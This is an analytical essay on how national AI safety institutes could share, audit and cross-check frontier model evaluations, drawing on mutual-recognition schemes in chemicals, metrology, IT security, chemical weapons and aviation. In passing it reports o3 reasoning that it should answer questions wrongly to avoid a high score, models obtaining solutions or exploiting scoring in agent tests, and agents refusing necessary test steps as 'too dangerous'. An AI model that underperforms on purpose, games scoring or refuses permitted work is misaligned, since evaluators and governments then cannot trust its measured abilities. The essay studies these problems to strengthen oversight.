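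The published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ slightly. Those from the Dutch government and the Élysée list verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version doesn't. Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce it. These criticisms are fair, but a reporting format could be useful without enforcement if the main institutes adopted it. The lack of shared limits is a bigger obstacle to dividing the work, because a lead institute wouldn't know which results its partners would consider alarming. The declaration also doesn't commit any country to accept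 another's findings.

### Would uniform methods spread the same error?

Institutes that use the same method tend to miss the same problems, and their agreement makes a wrong answer look more reliable. For example, if ten institutes had relied on the lenient automated judges from the 2025 agent exercise, they would all have overestimated how safe the agents were.

The Network's guide says that a more diverse set of questions makes a test less vulnerable to quirks the questions share. The same reasoning supports using several different tests. The guide also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to measure. If all the institutes automate in the same way, they may neglect the same abilities.

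Too much variety in methods makes disagreements between institutes impossible to interpret. When the American and British institutes disagreed in 2024 about whether o1 was ahead in cyber capabilities, they had used different challenges, so neither result could show that the other was wrong. Sharing software such as Inspect can also help institutes find errors. A fault in it affects everyone who uses it, but more people are likely to notice the fault.

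The institutes could get most of the benefit of both approaches by standardising records and scoring rules while varying tests and elicitation. A shared scoring rule can be wrong, so each institute would also mark a sample of answers by hand, as the guide already recommends for automated scoring.

For important tests, each institute could run the model twice, once with an agreed set-up and once with its own best methods. The British strand of the 2025 exercise similarly started from an agreed baseline. If two institutes' baseline scores differ by more than chance would explain, the institutes should look for a fault or an unrecorded difference. If the baseline scores match but one institute scores much higher with its own methods, its partners should generally use the higher score when judging what the model can do, provided the model didn't cheat.

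Institutes can feasibly run cyber ranges and biology question sets a second time, but they are unlikely to repeat long laboratory trials just to compare methods. For those trials, the lead institute would have to agree the main choices with its partners before starting, including who takes part, what help they get and what counts as success.

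## How can one institute check another's result?

A checking institute can do anything from reading the lead institute's report to testing the model again with its own methods. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order isn't strict, because someone who reads transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did) may notice a broken task that a rerun would repeat.

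| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Inconsistent figures, missing settings, claims that go beyond the evidence | Anything the lead left out | The report |
| Auditing transcripts | Cheating, refusals, broken tools, faulty tasks | What the model could have done with better prompts | Complete records, including the model's instructions |
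| Rescoring outputs | Wrong or lenient marking | Mistakes in how the lead ran the model | Outputs, answers and marking rules |
| Rerunning the same test | Chance results, faulty set-ups | Flaws in the test itself | The test and the same version of the model |
| Testing the same claim with a different test | Flaws peculiar to one test | Weaknesses that both tests share | The model, but not the lead's test |
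| Proficiency test | Poor elicitation, false alarms | Mistakes in any particular result | A model whose abilities the organiser knows |

### Checks that don't need the model

A reader can check only what the lead institute has written down. Canada's institute proposed a minimum for what a report should include in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay published by the Canadian government department ISED. Under this proposal, a report should give the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

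Even a fairly detailed report may not show whether one institute checked another's work, which is what a partner most wants to know. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, for example, CAISI gives one set of results for both institutes and doesn't say which of them ran each test.

Transcripts can reveal errors in the test itself. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited a public test in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. They started with tasks that nearly every model failed and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, because both patterns can indicate a faulty task. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors. Nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or marking errors.

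The researchers measured how many tasks a model solved on all five of its attempts. Thirteen models averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks, which implies that they consistently solved fewer than 2% of the faulty ones. A second institute rerunning the original test would have got the same misleadingly low score. An audit would have caught the problem, and another research team had already found many of the same faults.

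Refusals can also cause a low score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an unexpectedly poor result on Cybench, the public set of hacking challenges. In some transcripts, agents called a necessary step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many ways. The team therefore had another model read whole transcripts and sort them into four groups, ranging from an honest attempt to persistent refusal.

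Staff from the British and American institutes helped write that guide, so the two already have a common method for auditing each other. CAISI also has a tool that combines the verdicts of three AI reviewers on each transcript. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that using AI reviewers brings back the problem of unreliable automated marking. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is easier than doing the original task, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from extra runs. That is probably right for obvious faults, but people still need to check a sample, including transcripts in which the AI reviewer found nothing.

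An audit shows only what the model did, which may be less than it can do. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good score would count against it. An auditor could spot that plan in the reasoning, but a model that underperformed on purpose without writing down its plan would look like a weak model.

Rescoring catches a narrower set of errors, but they can be large. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and that overly strict marking on another test led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A checker could have found either error from the saved outputs. The checker should use human markers who haven't seen the original scores, or at least a different judge model, because Dubois and colleagues warn that automated judges sometimes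 favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

### Checks that need a model

To rerun a test, the checker needs much more help from both the lead and the developer. It needs the lead's records, because without them it might run a slightly different test and mistake the difference for an error. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide from the Network (NAAIMES), asks evaluators to keep these records.

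Developers publish much less than this about their own tests. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), they usually report scores and selected examples without enough material for an outsider to repeat the work. The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report and a risk assessment, but important sections were redacted. Developers can make tests repeatable, however. The same paper credits Anthropic with using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that others could reproduce it.

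A checker may also have too little time to test a model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, although under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. If a lead institute got four days, a checker would have to test at the same time or start after the release.

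Developers have also promised little outside replication of their evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for replication by third parties. The framework offered outside testing only where OpenAI thought it necessary and didn't commit the company to routine replication.

Testing the same claim with a different test avoids some of these difficulties, because the lead institute doesn't have to hand over its questions, and it can also provide stronger evidence. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular, a private security company, both found that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do in cyber tasks. A fault in one of AISI's tasks is unlikely to explain a similar result from Irregular.

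The disadvantage is that a disagreement is hard to explain, as with o1's hacking skills in 2024. A checker with enough time should therefore also rerun part of the lead's test.

A proficiency test checks the institute instead of a particular result, and laboratories in other fields take such tests routinely. For AI, an organiser could train a downloadable model to do badly on hacking tasks unless the prompt includes a worked example, then send it to every institute without disclosing that training. Any institute that reported weak hacking skills would have failed to elicit the model's full ability. The organiser could also send a model that really is weak, to see whether any institute wrongly reports strong skills.

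None of the institutes' published joint exercises has included a test like this. It would cost little compared with a laboratory trial, and no developer would have to give access to an unreleased model. But a weakness that someone has trained into a model may be easier or harder to overcome than a natural one, and institutes would probably try harder if they knew it was a proficiency test. The results would still be useful, because governments now have almost no information about how often each institute misses a real ability.

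### Why negative results are harder to check

If an institute reports that a model broke into a practice network, it can let a partner watch the model do it again. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the task, though not how reliably. The partner mainly has to rule out cheating by the model. CAISI searched the records of its past agent tests and found that some models had obtained solutions and others had exploited the scoring.

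Uplift studies are an exception. A positive result is a difference between two groups of people, so a partner institute can't confirm it by watching one volunteer succeed. The partner would have to examine the data or run another trial.

A model can fail an evaluation for many reasons, and a rerun may repeat the cause. The AI Security Institute found that no model it tested could finish "The Last Ones", its simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If two institutes had each set a limit of 10 million, both would have reported that no model could complete the attack, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. A fixed limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones governments worry about most.

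Chance can also produce a negative result. Kimi K3 completed that network once in ten runs. If its true success rate was 10%, there was a 35% chance that all ten runs would fail. The institutes might then have reported that it couldn't complete the attack, even though an attacker who ran it 20 times would have had an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit.

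More runs reduce the role of chance, but they don't fix poor elicitation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering work would let the model solve more tasks. A partner that receives a negative result should therefore read the lead's elicitation records, especially to see whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. With Mythos Preview, for example, the AI Security Institute expected further improvement beyond its limit of 100 million tokens. A negative result is much more convincing if doubling the token budget no longer raises the score.

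*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety findings should remain provisional until other teams have tried to disprove them. That is a good standard for negative results, where an institute did not find the ability it tested for, but governments can't apply it fully when a release is days away. They could instead give a negative result an expiry date and ask the checking institute to spend its time on new ways of eliciting the ability. For a positive result, an audit and a short rerun would often be enough.

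### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the lead institute sees a model complete a cyber range in three of ten runs, and the checking institute sees it succeed in six of ten. Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview produced these counts on the British range. The checker's rate is twice the lead's, which looks like a serious disagreement.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the true success rate is the same for both institutes. The two institutes saw a total of nine successes in 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among 20 runs, and 62,120 of them split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six. Dividing the second number by the first gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37.

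This doesn't show that the institutes agree. The same counts are compatible with a true success rate for the checker anywhere from about 12 percentage points below the lead's to 60 points above it. With so few runs, the test can detect only large differences. If the lead had three successes, the checker could have anywhere from none to eight without the difference reaching the usual 5% significance threshold.

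Each institute would need about 40 runs to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% by the standard formula, or nearly 50 by the stricter Fisher's test. With ten runs each, the chance is only about 12%. Forty runs would cost about $3,400 at the $85 a run that AISI paid to test Claude Opus on the range. Institutes can afford that, so those that want to compare cyber results have little reason to stop at ten runs unless the developer limits their time.

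A checker can decide how many runs to do as the test proceeds. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. But the checker should choose the stopping rule before it sees the lead's score, because a match provides very little evidence if the checker kept testing until it got one. NAAIMES likewise considers it best practice to write down and approve the planned experiments before starting work with a model.

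Question sets require more care, because a confidence interval may not show how much the checker's score should vary. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. That is the range to expect on other sets of similar questions. If the checker uses the same 100 questions, the scores should usually be closer, so a score of 75 would be a good reason to look for a fault even though it falls inside the interval. Comparing the answers question by question would be better than comparing total scores, since two institutes could both record a score of 83 while the model got different questions right.

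### Comparing results with the E_n score

Laboratories have a simple way to check whether two measurements agree within their stated uncertainties, called the E_n score. It divides the difference between the results by their combined uncertainty:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, which usually cover about 95% of the likely values. If E_n is between −1 and 1, the results agree. Otherwise, at least one laboratory has probably made an error or understated its uncertainty.

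If the expanded uncertainty in the example above is twice the standard error, the results with ten runs each are 60% ± 31 points and 30% ± 29 points. The combined uncertainty is about 42 points, so E_n is 30/42, or 0.71, and the results agree. With 40 runs each and the same success rates, the uncertainties fall to about 15.5 and 14.5 points and E_n rises to 1.41, so the institutes would have a disagreement to explain.

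The E_n score would be useful for AI evaluations because it requires each institute to state how uncertain it is. But an institute can make its result agree with almost any other by claiming a large enough uncertainty. Suppose both institutes in the 40-run example added 20 points of uncertainty for imperfect elicitation. E_n would drop to about 0.85, and their results would count as agreeing even though the results themselves had not changed.

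Poor elicitation also mostly lowers scores, so a symmetric uncertainty doesn't represent its effect well. The institutes could calculate E_n from run-to-run variation only and describe their elicitation separately. They would then use E_n to find faults in the set-up, not to decide how dangerous the model is.

### What if two institutes disagree?

Governments need to set a rule for acting on conflicting results before they know which model it will affect. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models tested are dangerous, and that each institute detects the danger in 80% of those and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe models. These numbers are invented, and the example also assumes that the institutes' errors are independent.

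| Rule | Real dangers detected | False alarm rate | Missed dangers per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on one institute | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Act if either raises an alarm | 96% | 19% | 4 | 171 |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 64% | 1% | 36 | 9 |

The second row is calculated from the chance that both institutes miss a danger (0.2 × 0.2, or 4%) and the chance that neither raises a false alarm (0.9 × 0.9, or 81%). The third row uses the chance that both detect a danger (0.8 × 0.8, or 64%) and the chance that both raise a false alarm about a safe model (0.1 × 0.1, or 1%).

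Acting on either alarm catches 32 more dangerous models than requiring both, but it also raises 162 more false alarms. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, provided that "acting" means a short delay and more tests. If it means a permanent ban, false alarms would do much more harm, and developers would soon refuse access.

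On these assumptions, when only one institute raises an alarm, the model is dangerous about one time in six. That risk is too high to ignore, but a single alarm isn't proof of danger. Governments could therefore investigate any single alarm and reserve stronger measures for cases where the investigation supports the alarm.

When two institutes' results disagree, they should first check the explanations that are easiest to test. They would compare model versions, safeguards and token limits, then read each other's transcripts for cheating or broken tools. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, the institute that found nothing should try to reproduce the success with the other's set-up. If it succeeds, its original test probably failed to elicit the ability. If it can't, even with the same model and settings, the institute that reported the ability should demonstrate it again. They shouldn't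 average the two results, because a real success shows that the model has the ability even if another institute couldn't elicit it.

All of this depends on the institutes making different mistakes. Suppose half of each institute's missed dangers and half of its false alarms come from causes they share. Acting when either institute raises an alarm would then detect about 89% of dangers instead of 96%. Acting only when both do would wrongly flag about 5% of safe models instead of 1%. If they shared every cause of error, either rule would detect 80% of dangers and wrongly flag 10% of safe models, the same as one institute alone.

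UK AISI has called for shared elicitation practices. Such practices might help weaker institutes, but like other uniform methods, they would add to these shared causes of error. Thurnherr similarly warns of a research "monoculture" and argues that duplication can be important in a young field.

Institutes may also share an incentive to avoid upsetting the developer. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with companies' unreleased models and its free use of their products encourage a cordial relationship with those companies. A second institute isn't fully independent either if it might lose access to unreleased models for confirming a worrying result.

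The checking institute can stay partly independent by recording its own result before it reads the lead institute's. It could also use a different judge model and assign the elicitation to people who haven't worked with the lead's team. The institutes would need to exchange technical details afterwards to explain any disagreement, but many of those details are secret.

### What do institutes keep from each other?

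Three kinds of secret make checking harder: dangerous test items, developers' confidential information and classified knowledge about threats. If a test draws on classified knowledge, the lead institute may not be able to explain why it chose a particular task, and the partner then can't judge whether the task measures the right thing.

Thurnherr proposed in 2025 that the British and American institutes sort their information into three classes, based on whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help a rival build more capable AI or make misuse easier.

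| Class | Examples | Sharing with the Network |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | By default |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed evaluation methods, results after release, forecasts of abilities | Case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' proprietary information | Not by default |

This is a sensible way to limit leaks, but it would make checking very difficult. Reading a report on an unreleased model is the weakest form of checking, yet even for that a partner would need "High Trust" information. After the release, the partner could see the results and detailed methods only if the lead agreed to share them in that particular case. With the "No Brainers", it could build a similar test but could not check the lead's.

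Thurnherr allows that the institutes might share "High Trust" information with particular allies. Such sharing suits checks between two institutes better than checks across the whole Network. An institute leading on biology could send its full results to one checking institute, and the other members would get both institutes' conclusions.

Canada's institute, by contrast, holds that evaluators should by default disclose as much as they safely can. According to ISED, the amount should depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments could get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer could get full details of any vulnerability.

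ISED suggests that an evaluator that can't share a dataset explain how it made and validated the questions, with made-up examples if possible. This would help a partner judge whether the questions were sensible, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong answer in the marking key, so it can't replace an audit.

The essay treats members of the Network as trustworthy recipients of material such as jailbreak methods, while Thurnherr worries that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Each position fits its author's perspective. Thurnherr was writing about the interests of the two institutes with the most to share, while Canada's institute ran no models in the Network's joint exercises and has more to gain from openness. Neither proposal is binding, but Thurnherr's is probably closer to how governments will treat results from unreleased models.

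### Staff exchanges, secure rooms and held-back items

An institute could send someone to work inside its partner instead of asking for copies of secret test material. A visiting biologist could read the dangerous questions, re-grade a sample of answers and ask why the team chose its method, without any files leaving the building. The recent British agreements with Australia and Canada allow for staff exchanges. But small institutes have few specialists to lend, and a visitor who spends a year with the lead institute's team may start to share its assumptions. For classified work, visitors would also need security clearance, which only close allies are likely to grant.

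A secure room would let the checker inspect records on the lead's computers and leave with only its conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a similar approach for transcripts, which would remove identifying details and give independent evaluators restricted access. A visit to the room could last days instead of months, so it would use less of the checker's staff time than an exchange.

The lead might leave out embarrassing runs, by accident or on purpose. To guard against that, it could send the checker a digital fingerprint of every transcript as soon as the test ends. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about the contents. The checker would pick transcripts at random from the full list and confirm that each one matched its code. This wouldn't expose runs the lead never listed, but the checker could compare the list with the developer's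 record of how often the lead had used the model.

ISED recommends that evaluators keep part of a test private and compare a model's scores on the private and published parts. A much higher score on the published part would suggest that the model had seen those questions in training. The essay adds that withholding a small portion won't help much, since developers can train models on new questions written to resemble the published ones.

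The check would be better if the partner wrote the private items itself and the lead never saw them. If the model does about as well on the partner's items as on the lead's, the lead's result is less likely to come from a quirk of its own questions. The partner would need more than 20 items, though, because with 20 items and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

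If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record every private test question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and model owners both need protection, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. An institute could retire each question after sending it to a developer's server, but it would need a steady supply of new ones. It could also ask the developer to install the model on government computers, which would protect the questions but put the model, the company's most valuable asset, at greater risk.

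Secure rooms are probably the best way to audit biology results, and privately written items the best way to check question sets. Staff exchanges suit partners that expect to work together for years. None of these arrangements lets a checker see confidential information about an unreleased model if the developer objects. The lead should therefore settle the checker's access when it negotiates its own, by asking the developer to name a checking institute, specify which records that institute may see, and keep the tested version available until the check is finished.

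## What do other fields show about accepting foreign test results?

In fields other than AI, governments have relied on foreign test results for decades. A toxicology study from Brazil can support a pesticide application in Japan, and Canada recognises some German security certificates for IT products. No AI institute is publicly known to have given up a test because it trusted another institute's result.

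A country can accept data, a certificate or a decision from abroad. Data are the findings of a test, such as liver damage in rats given a certain dose. A certificate is a statement by a recognised body that a product or measurement meets a standard. A decision determines whether something is allowed, such as whether an airliner may carry passengers. Accepting a decision saves a country the most work, because it relies on the other country's judgment as well as its measurements, but it also exposes the country to the most harm if that judgment was poor.

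### Chemicals

The oldest of the five arrangements covers safety tests on chemicals such as pesticides, food additives and cosmetics. OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires member countries to accept each other's test data. The preamble cites a need to make better use of "scarce test facilities and specialist manpower", which is also the main argument for dividing AI evaluations. According to OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, all 38 members and seven other countries now take part.

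A study qualifies if the laboratory used one of more than 160 agreed test methods and followed the principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which cover how it plans, records and archives its work. A receiving country can't then ask anyone to repeat the study (OECD, 2015). But it can interpret the results in its own way, ask for further tests if it needs more information, and decide whether to allow the product on the market. Two countries could therefore accept the same rat study, and one could ban the pesticide while the other limits its use.

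Each country has a monitoring programme that inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies. Because laboratories must archive their raw data, inspectors can reconstruct a study long after it ended. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries visit each programme and watch a full inspection. The system depends on governments checking each other's inspectors, which is much cheaper than repeating the studies.

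A country outside the OECD first agrees to accept the other participating countries' data, but they don't have to accept its data until its monitoring programme has passed an evaluation. Acceptance is also limited to the kinds of testing that a country's programme covers. If the programme inspects only laboratories that test industrial chemicals, the other countries don't have to accept its pesticide data.

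Governments developed the GLP principles after some discovered in the 1970s that laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies. The system has made fraud harder but hasn't ended it. In 2020, German authorities were investigating LPT, a private laboratory, over suspected breaches of animal welfare rules, and media reports alleged that it had manipulated results. BfR, a German risk assessment agency, nevertheless stood by the European assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. Its *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020) explains that LPT had supplied 24 of the more than 900 studies and publications in the assessment, and that none of the 24 was a long-term toxicity study, the main type of evidence on whether the substance causes cancer. According to Ctgb's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), the group of authorities then reviewing glyphosate would reject LPT's studies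 if fraud were proven.

The assessment could do without one laboratory's results because so many other laboratories had contributed. If AI institutes divided their work by risk domain and had to discard results from the institute leading on biology, they would have little other evidence about biological risks.

In *Notes from the MHRA GLP Stakeholder Engagement Meeting*, Goodwin (2021) describes a cruder fraud. Someone outside Britain copied a British laboratory's report template, filled in invented data and submitted the result as the laboratory's work. All the participating countries received a warning so they could reject the data if it turned up again. Goodwin also reports that British inspectors recorded 13 critical deficiencies in 43 inspections in 2019–20. In one case, missing raw data and unreported results made it impossible to reconstruct a study. If a country with long experience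 of GLP still finds such problems, AI institutes should expect to find some in each other's work.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. The institutes can't expect to save nearly as much, because about 1,000 new chemicals enter the market every year, while only a few developers make leading AI models.

### Measurement

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. In 1999, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up an arrangement under which these institutes recognise one another's standards and calibration certificates. Its text, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), describes a technical arrangement among the institutes' directors that is not legally binding.

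The institutes check each other through key comparisons. Several institutes measure the same thing, such as a metal weight that travels from one to the next, and the organisers usually calculate a reference value from the results. They then publish how far each institute's result was from that value and the uncertainty of the difference, which are also the inputs to an E_n score. Each institute also needs a quality system, and other institutes may visit to examine its procedures.

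A BIPM database, which anyone can search, lists the measurements each institute can make, over what range and with what uncertainty. Under the arrangement, the institutes recognise each other's certificates only for the capabilities listed there.

Suppose an institute claims that it can calibrate a one-kilogram weight to within 20 micrograms, but in a comparison its result is 50 micrograms from the reference value. If the institute can't resolve the difference, the database records the deviation, and the institute must either withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty, perhaps 60 micrograms. If it states a larger uncertainty, customers can still use its certificates for work that doesn't need the greater precision.

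A country gives up very little by joining the arrangement. The agreement covers the institute that signs and doesn't necessarily extend to the country's regulators, which can still refuse a foreign certificate. An institute may recognise the others' standards but not their certificates, and it can leave with six months' notice.

The main difficulty seems to have been the amount of work. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) reports that by 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries on what institutes could measure. Some of the comparisons dated from about 1988, so institutes had averaged at least 50 a year. The working group made nine recommendations for running the arrangement. Most were in place by the end of 2018, and the renewal of the database took until October 2019, according to BIPM's *Review of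 the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*. By comparison, the ten members of the AI Network have published three joint exercises.

### IT security

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the manufacturer, examines the product, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other countries recognise that certificate. Experts from the participating countries periodically assess each other's certification bodies.

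Evaluations have seven assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, which indicate how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. At EAL 2, they rely mostly on an outline of the design, the manufacturer's test results and some tests of their own. At EAL 4, they also study the detailed design and source code.

The original CCRA, signed in 2000, recognised certificates up to EAL 4. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the 2014 version recognises them only up to EAL 2, unless the evaluation followed a "collaborative protection profile". Such a profile is a set of security requirements that several countries have written together for one type of product, with agreed ways of testing them. Countries therefore accept each other's lighter checks without a shared profile, but accept deeper ones only if they have first agreed how to do them.

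A smaller group of European countries went further in the SOG-IS agreement. They generally recognised certificates up to EAL 4, and higher ones only in certain technical domains such as smart cards. The annexes to SOG-IS (2010) list these domains and the certification bodies that qualified. This is probably the closest precedent for dividing AI evaluations by specialty, because a country could trust a foreign body's deepest evaluations in one subject without trusting them in every subject.

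The CCRA also allows countries to take part without doing any evaluations. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* distinguishes participants that issue certificates from those that only recognise them. Cyprus joined the second group in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority. Small AI institutes could take a similar role, though they would depend entirely on other countries' tests.

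Even within the cap, a country may refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its laws, and especially if the product would protect classified information. This exception probably helped cautious agencies sign. The participants listed in the Common Criteria (2000) arrangement include Australia's Defence Signals Directorate and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, which also collect foreign intelligence.

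A properly certified product can still have a serious flaw. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues disclosed that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak encryption keys, so that attackers could work out some private keys from the public ones. The library had been in use since at least 2012, including in chips certified at EAL 5 or above, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Recognizing the chips' certification did not protect other countries from the flaw, because they were relying on evaluations that had missed it.

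### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples from inspections and suspected attacks to designated laboratories in its member countries. At least two laboratories analyse each sample it sends out. They report which chemicals they found, and the member governments decide how to respond. Of the five arrangements, this one tests its laboratories most rigorously.

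To keep its status, a laboratory must show once per calendar year that it can still do the work, usually by taking a proficiency test, according to OPCW (2026). There are separate tests for environmental samples, such as soil, and for biomedical samples, and OPCW (2025) allows a laboratory to take part in one or both. As Atas (2026) describes the design, each participant receives two sets of three items:

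- a sample that imitates a real one
- a blank of similar material with nothing added
- a control that contains known chemicals

The blank shows whether the laboratory reports false positives, and the control helps to show whether it can detect chemicals that are present. Laboratories have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, according to *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* by Dstl, a British government laboratory. Dstl helped prepare the samples for the 56th environmental test, and the preparation took months of quality checks.

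A laboratory passes if its three most recent grades are three A's, or two A's and a B, according to OPCW (2026). If it fails, it may lose its designation or have it suspended, and in both cases it stops receiving real samples. Requiring good results in three tests makes it much harder for a weak laboratory to pass by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong laboratory has a 90% chance of an A and an 8% chance of a B on each test, while a weak one has a 60% chance of an A and a 20% chance of a B. If a single A or B were enough, the strong laboratory would pass 98% of the time and the weak one 80%. Under the three-test rule, the strong one passes about 92% of the time and the weak one about 43%.

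Governments can still reject the findings, even when the laboratory technique is good. The convention allows an inspected country to keep part of every sample or take duplicates, so it can run its own analysis. In April 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a chemical used to make BZ, to check the quality of the analysis.

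### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under an aviation safety agreement, Europe and the United States each rely heavily on the other's certification of aircraft. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a Boeing airliner, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues its own approval, but it examines only selected parts of the design and accepts the FAA's findings on the rest. This is close to accepting the FAA's decision, though EASA can ask questions and withhold its approval.

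Both agencies approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had itself delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing gave MCAS more power during development, and key FAA certification engineers later told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Europe was therefore relying on a check that was weaker than it looked, and couldn't have learned this from the FAA's certificate.

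EASA suspended 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then set four conditions for the aircraft's return. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, complete its own wider review of the design, be satisfied that investigators understood the accidents well enough, and confirm that pilots had received adequate training. The review covered other parts of the flight controls as well as MCAS, and how pilots would respond to failures. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

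The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later. EASA's terms differed slightly, in that it allowed pilots to silence a stall warning triggered in error and temporarily banned certain precision landings. Its director, Patrick Ky, said the agency would be more closely involved in checking American designs from then on, but Europe didn't abandon the agreement.

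EASA could do all this because it had kept engineers and test pilots capable of judging an airliner. An AI institute that kept only two specialists in a domain would struggle to take over the evaluation after a failure. EASA also had time, since the European suspension lasted more than 22 months. AI institutes might have much less, since within about three months one of Britain's cyber ranges went from unsolved to solvable by a model meant for public download.

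### The arrangements compared

| Field | What countries accept | Who checks the testers | What a country may refuse | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Test data | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors observe about every ten years | Another country's interpretation, and the product itself | Fraudulent and forged studies |
| Measurement | Standards and calibration certificates, within listed limits | Other institutes, through comparisons and reviews | Anything not on the list; regulators aren't bound | Unresolved deviations, heavy workload |
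| IT security | Certificates, mostly up to EAL 2 | National certification bodies, which other countries assess | Deeper evaluations, and products protecting classified information | Serious flaws in certified products |
| Chemical weapons | Laboratory findings | The OPCW, through regular proficiency tests | The conclusion; an inspected country can also test its own share of the sample | Failed tests, public dispute over a control sample |
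| Aviation | Most of the findings behind a certification decision | Each authority, through partial reviews of the other's work | Approval of the aircraft | A dangerous design that both authorities approved |

### What carries over to AI

The rule for chemicals, that countries share data but make their own decisions, suits AI institutes well. If Britain reported that a model could break into a practice network, Canada could accept the finding and still disagree about whether to delay the model's release. The ban on repeat tests would need to change so that a partner institute could ask the lead institute for extra runs with a higher token limit or a new elicitation method, though it would still agree not to demand that the lead institute redo an evaluation.

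However, AI data already contain much judgment. An agreed toxicology method specifies details such as how many animals to use and how long to observe them, but an AI score also reflects the evaluator's choices about elicitation. Partners that received only the score would therefore mistake a judgment for a measurement.

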